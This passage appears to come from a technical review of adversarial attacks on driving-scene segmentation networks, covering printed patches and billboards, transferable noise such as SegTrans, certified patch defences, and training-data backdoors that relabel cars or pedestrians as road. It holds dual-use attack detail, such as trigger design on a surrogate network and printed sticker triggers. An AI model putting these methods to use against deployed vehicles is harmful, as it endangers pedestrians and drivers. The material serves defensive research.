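Even a patch of random colours lowers the score, so the fair measure of the attack is the gap between the first two numbers in a cell. For the smallest patch, this gap is 8 points for DDRNet and 34 for PSPNet. The large gap for PSPNet fits Nakka and Salzmann's finding that networks which use more context are easier to attack from a distance. The patches made for one fixed position did the most damage, but they lost that advantage when the camera moved.

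### Billboards in a simulator and on a street

For the second test, Nesti and colleagues placed three billboards, each 3.75 by 7.5 metres, in a town in the driving simulator CARLA. They first trained the three fast networks further on simulated images. Since the simulator records the exact positions of the camera and the billboard, they could compute how a patch would look in each of 150 training pictures and optimise it for a single street corner. They then put the patches on the billboards and took new pictures.

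Each cell below gives the mIoU in per cent with random colours, with the EOT patch and with the patch made for that corner.

| Network | Corner 1 | Corner 2 | Corner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 51 / 49 / 48 | 64 / 61 / 61 | 63 / 59 / 59 |
| BiSeNet | 44 / 36 / 31 | 60 / 58 / 58 | 47 / 46 / 45 |
| DDRNet | 51 / 46 / 46 | 62 / 52 / 49 | 65 / 58 / 59 |

The patch made for the corner lowered the networks' scores by two to six points in seven of the nine cases and by 13 points in the other two. Patches optimised for a fixed position, the most damaging kind on Cityscapes, never lowered scores by more than two points. In most cases, the networks mislabelled only the area around the billboard.

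For the last test, Nesti and colleagues collected 1,000 images by driving through their own city with a dashboard camera, optimised a patch against ICNet on those images, and printed it as a one-by-two-metre poster. In the published example, the poster changes the labels over a sizeable area around it, while a poster of random colours does not. Distant parts of the scene keep their labels, and the effect weakens as the distance to the camera grows. They show label maps for this test but no scores. They say the test was hard to run because it needed a corner without much traffic where the network worked well, a large and expensive print, and steady weather.

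They conclude that the practical relevance of such attacks is questionable. Their results support this for the scene as a whole, but less well for a pedestrian, because someone waiting next to an advertising panel stands in the area that the patch affects. The attack didn't target a particular class, and the scores are averages over classes, so the tests can't show whether the network stopped recognizing the people near the billboards.

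Other printed patches have worked at close range. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore an A4 sheet on the chest while a phone in a vehicle filmed the scene. An object detector recognised the person with over 90% confidence when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when it carried the printed patch. The detector draws boxes rather than segmenting the image, and an attacker would have to get the pattern onto the victim's clothes. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested segmentation on simple solid shapes. A patch optimised on simulated images and then printed made the network label a real cylinder as a cube. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguised patches as manhole covers and used them in simulation to fool segmentation networks and networks that estimate depth from one camera.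 Such a patch lies on the road, where an attacker can easily place it and few people would question it.

### A patch made for one network barely affects another

An attacker who doesn't know which network a car runs must rely on a patch made for one network also working on others. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* tested this with six fast convolutional networks and the transformer SegFormer. For each network, the researchers optimised one 200×200-pixel patch on the Cityscapes training images, pasted it into the centre of the validation images, and ran all seven networks on the patched images. They simplified the loss used by Nesti and colleagues, counting only the pixels that the network still classified correctly.

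The table gives the mIoU in per cent. The last column gives the largest drop in mIoU, in points, caused by a patch made for another network.

| Network | Random patch | Patch made for this network | Largest loss from another network's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 90.0 | 79.1 | 0.1 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2 | 73.2 | 0.1 |
| PIDNet-S | 86.5 | 77.9 | 0.2 |
| ICNet | 65.6 | 62.0 | 0.2 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1 | 65.1 | 0.0 |
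| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
| SegFormer | 81.2 | 44.9 | 0.2 |

Patches did not transfer even between the three versions of PIDNet, which differ mainly in size. The clean scores of these three are suspiciously high compared with the 77% to 82% reached by the five networks that Maag and colleagues tested. The downloaded versions may have been trained on the validation images as well, but this would hardly explain why a patch made on one network does not affect another.

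How far the damage spread also depended on the kind of network. In the convolutional networks it mostly stayed near the patch. PIDNet-L, for example, labelled a piece of road in front of the car as sidewalk. SegFormer labelled sky and vegetation at the left and top of the image, far from the patch, as building. SegFormer is a transformer, so a pattern in one place can influence its labels everywhere. Patches therefore reverse part of the ranking under whole-image noise, where SegFormer tended to hold up best.

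The test was easier for the attacker than a real street in one respect. The researchers scaled, cropped and mirrored the scenes during optimisation but always pasted the patch at the same size in the centre, whereas a real poster's apparent size and angle change as a car approaches. But the attack was weak, because each patch was optimised against a single network with no attempt to make it transfer to others. The researchers plan to optimise patches against several networks at once.

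### Noise that carries over to other networks

Invisible noise transfers to other networks much better when the attacker designs it to. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons why ordinary noise is weaker on a second network. Segmentation networks use an object's surroundings to correct their labels, and each network relies on different regions of the picture, so noise made for one network misses the regions another relies on.

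Their attack hides most of the picture while it computes the noise. At each step, the attacker divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one random square of 32×32 pixels in each cell, and blacks out the rest. The attacker does this five times with different squares and adds up the losses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{j=1}^{5} L_{CE}\big(f_{sur}((x+\delta) \odot m_j),\; y\big)$$

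The mask $m_j$ is 1 inside the visible squares and 0 elsewhere, and $f_{sur}$ is the surrogate, the attacker's own network. If a square shows only a cyclist's shoulder, the surrogate can't use the wheels below to recognise the rider, so the noise has to work on the shoulder alone. Ten steps with a noise budget of 8/255 are enough.

The table gives the mIoU, in per cent, that two undefended networks kept on Cityscapes under attack. MI-FGSM is a multi-step attack that carries momentum from one step to the next, and EBAD combines several surrogate networks.

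| Attacked network | Noise computed on | PGD | MI-FGSM | EBAD | SegTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ (64.1 clean) | FCN | 19.8 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| DeepLabV3+ | PSPNet | 25.6 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| DeepLabV3+ | DeepLabV1 | 20.6 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 10.0 |
| PSPNet (60.6 clean) | FCN | 41.9 | 26.9 | 22.3 | 11.1 |
| PSPNet | DeepLabV1 | 40.2 | 26.4 | 24.4 | 10.1 |
| PSPNet | DeepLabV3+ | 44.7 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 12.3 |

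Part of SegTrans's lead over PGD comes from larger noise. Both attacks could change each colour value by up to eight levels, but the typical change was about 7.5 levels for SegTrans and 3.2 for PGD, judging by the paper's figures for how closely the attacked images match the originals. MI-FGSM is the fairer comparison, at about 6.3 levels, and SegTrans still does considerably more damage than MI-FGSM.

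Noise transferred best between networks with the same backbone. When Song and colleagues computed it on an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone, a PSPNet with the same backbone scored 1.8% mIoU under attack, while one with a MobileNet backbone scored 17.9%. Many developers start from the same few public backbones, so an attacker could often guess the right one. The networks in these tests had also learned the same classes from the same kind of images, and an attacker would find that harder to reproduce if a car maker trained on private data.

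Song and colleagues also attacked a DeepLabV3+ that had been adversarially trained on PASCAL VOC with FGSM or SegPGD. Its mIoU under the transferred noise was below 40%, compared with 13% to 18% without that training, depending on the surrogate. The training therefore raised mIoU by at most 27 points. Their surrogates had not been adversarially trained. In the RP-PGD study, noise computed on one adversarially trained network badly degraded another's segmentation, which suggests that an attacker who expects such a target should use an adversarially trained surrogate.

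### What noise training offers against a patch

The usual training attack can change every colour value in an image by up to eight levels, whereas a patch can change values by up to 255 levels but covers only a few per cent of the image. The training loop never produces patched images, so the min-max objective gives no reason to expect protection against them. Some benefit might still carry over. DDC-AT, for example, helped against SegPAR, which changes a few pixels as strongly as possible. But that attacker saw only label maps, and scattered pixels don't form a coherent pattern that a network can mistake for an object. Nesti and colleagues and the researchers who compared seven networks attacked only undefended ones, so their scores don't show whether adversarial training protects against patches.

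Developers can train on patches instead of noise. The inner attack then has to optimise the patch's position as well as its colours, and it has to find a strong patch again each time the weights change. Meta adversarial training was designed to reduce that work by storing patches. Patch training would cover only certain patch sizes and, as with noise training, there would be evidence that the network resists the attacks tried so far but no proof that it resists others.

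Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that simple white-box attacks easily broke most patch defences that clean the image first. They therefore looked for defences with a mathematical guarantee.

### Proving that no patch of a given size can change a label

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) extended such guarantees to segmentation. Its method, Demasked Smoothing, works with any segmentation network without retraining. It hides parts of the image, uses a second network to fill the gaps with plausible content, segments each filled-in version, and compares the results.

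In its stronger form, certified recovery, the method produces a correct label despite the patch:

1. The defender cuts the image into vertical strips as wide as the largest patch they want to resist.
2. They make five masked copies. The first shows only strips 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows strips 2, 7, 12 and so on, up to the fifth.
3. The second network fills in the hidden strips of each copy, and the segmentation network labels all five.
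4. Each pixel gets the label that most of the five label maps give it.

A patch no wider than a strip can touch at most two strips, so it can affect at most two of the five copies. If all five agree on a pixel, such a patch leaves at least three votes unchanged and cannot change the label. In general, if a patch can affect $T$ copies, the method needs at least $2T+1$.

Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee. The defender makes copies of the image, each with a strip masked in a different position, so that at least one copy hides the patch completely. If the network gives every copy the same label as the full image, the defender accepts that label; otherwise, the method raises an alert. Detection leaves the original network's label map unchanged, so accuracy on unattacked images doesn't drop.

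The table shows results on ADE20K, for patches covering 0.5% of the image in recovery and 1% in detection. "Certified recall" is the share of a class's pixels that are correct with a guarantee, averaged over classes. Large classes, such as road, building and sky, fill more than a fifth of the images they appear in. All figures are percentages.

| Mode and network | mIoU without attack | Pixels correct and certified | Certified recall, large classes | Certified recall, all classes |
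|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, BEiT-B | 24.9 | 46.2 | 41.3 | 13.0 |
| Recovery, PSPNet | 19.2 | 44.9 | 34.1 | 10.8 |
| Detection, BEiT-B | 53.1 | 63.6 | 57.3 | 32.6 |
| Detection, PSPNet | 44.4 | 60.6 | 50.0 | 26.4 |

Recovery more than halves the clean mIoU of BEiT-B, from 53.1% to 24.9%, and the construction explains why small objects suffer most. In a 1024×512 image, a patch covering 0.5% of the area is about 51 pixels wide. The distant pedestrian, 20 pixels wide, usually fits inside one strip, so four of the five copies don't show her. The second network will probably fill the gap with more hedge rather than a person, and four votes for vegetation then outweigh one for person. The defence could therefore remove her from the segmentation map even when there is no attack.

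Detection keeps her in the map, but it raises false alerts for 20% of the correctly labelled pixels on clean images, or roughly 100,000 pixels in every frame of that size. Software would need another rule to decide which alerts should trigger braking. The method also takes a lot of computation. Certifying 2,000 images for recovery took 1.2 hours on five graphics processors, or about eleven processor-seconds per image.

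Yatsura and colleagues point out that better engineering can't help when a patch completely covers a small object, because even a human viewer couldn't label it. Their guarantee also holds only for patches up to a size the defender chose in advance. Later work still uses masking, including *MRCert* (2026), which applies it to images that already contain an attacker's patch when they reach the deployed system.

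Guarantees against noise have become much faster. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built networks whose output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The lead of a pixel's best class over the second then gives a radius $R$, a size of noise below which the label can't flip. To flip $n$ pixels at once, the attacker needs noise whose total size $\varepsilon$ satisfies

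$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

with the weakest pixels counted first. If each of a pedestrian's 1,000 pixels has a radius of 0.1, noise of total size 1 can flip at most 100 of them. Massena and colleagues can apply the calculation to missed pixels or to the IoU of a single class as well as to the whole image, and it takes less than a tenth of a second for a Cityscapes image of 1024×1024 pixels. An older kind of certificate, randomized smoothing, segments many noisy copies of the image and, as *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains, abstains on pixels where no class wins clearly. By Massena and colleagues' account, one version of it took 1,204 seconds per image.

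These certificates cover only changes up to a certain total size, and a patch is far too large. With colour values between 0 and 1, turning a 51×51-pixel square from mid-grey to black and white is a change of total size 44, compared with 1 in the example above.

### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data. The trained network then behaves normally unless an image contains a certain mark, called the trigger. Labelling street images by hand is slow, so developers have a reason to buy labelled images from others, and an attacker could supply altered ones.

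Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, attacked networks for driving scenes by altering their training data. The attacker adds a faint trigger, such as a circle one eighth as wide as the object, to cars in some of the images and changes the labels of those cars to "road". The attacker chooses the trigger's shape, size and strength on a surrogate network, so they need no access to the target network. The researchers argue that a printed sticker can serve as the trigger once the network is in use.

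On the driving dataset BDD100K, a ConvNeXt-T network with such a backdoor labelled 94.3% of the pixels of marked cars as road. Its mIoU on clean images was 63.1%, compared with 63.2% for a network without a backdoor, so an ordinary test would not reveal it. The trigger worked best in the middle of the car, but it still changed the labels of 70% of the pixels when placed elsewhere in the image. A backdoor that relabelled cars as vegetation was just as successful. The next table shows the results for other classes relabelled as road.

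| Class to hide | Pixels relabelled as road |
|---|---|
| Car | 94.3% |
| Bicycle | 79.7% |
| Bus | 78.5% |
| Person | 75.0% |
| Truck | 72.6% |
| Rider | 40.5% |
| Motorcycle | 40.5% |
| Train | 1.4% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on trains to how rarely trains appear in the dataset. Rarity may also protect riders to some extent, because a class with few examples gives the attacker little data to poison. Zhang and colleagues also found that a backdoor works better when the network's internal features for the two classes are similar.

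They tried six defences against their attacks. Retraining on clean data worked best, but even after retraining on a tenth of the dataset, the backdoor still relabelled 53% of the car pixels. After removing the least active parts of the network's last layer, it still relabelled about 93%. Three methods for detecting images with a trigger did little better than guessing in most cases.

Adversarial training was not among the six, and its objective is a poor fit for the problem. It assumes that the labels are right. For a poisoned image $x^t$ with the false label map $y^t$, it becomes

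$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x^t+\delta),\; y^t\big)$$

If the label map marks a pedestrian with a trigger as road, the inner attack looks for noise that makes the network label her as anything else. The weight update then trains the network to keep the label "road" despite the noise, which could make the backdoor more reliable. On clean images, the training attack can't reproduce the trigger, because a black shape blended in at 40% strength darkens a mid-grey value by about 51 levels, six times the usual budget. The attack might still find a fainter version, and training on that with the correct labels could weaken the backdoor somewhat.

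In a poisoned example, the label map marks road where the photograph clearly shows a person, so a developer who pays a second team to review bought labels may find the attack before training begins.
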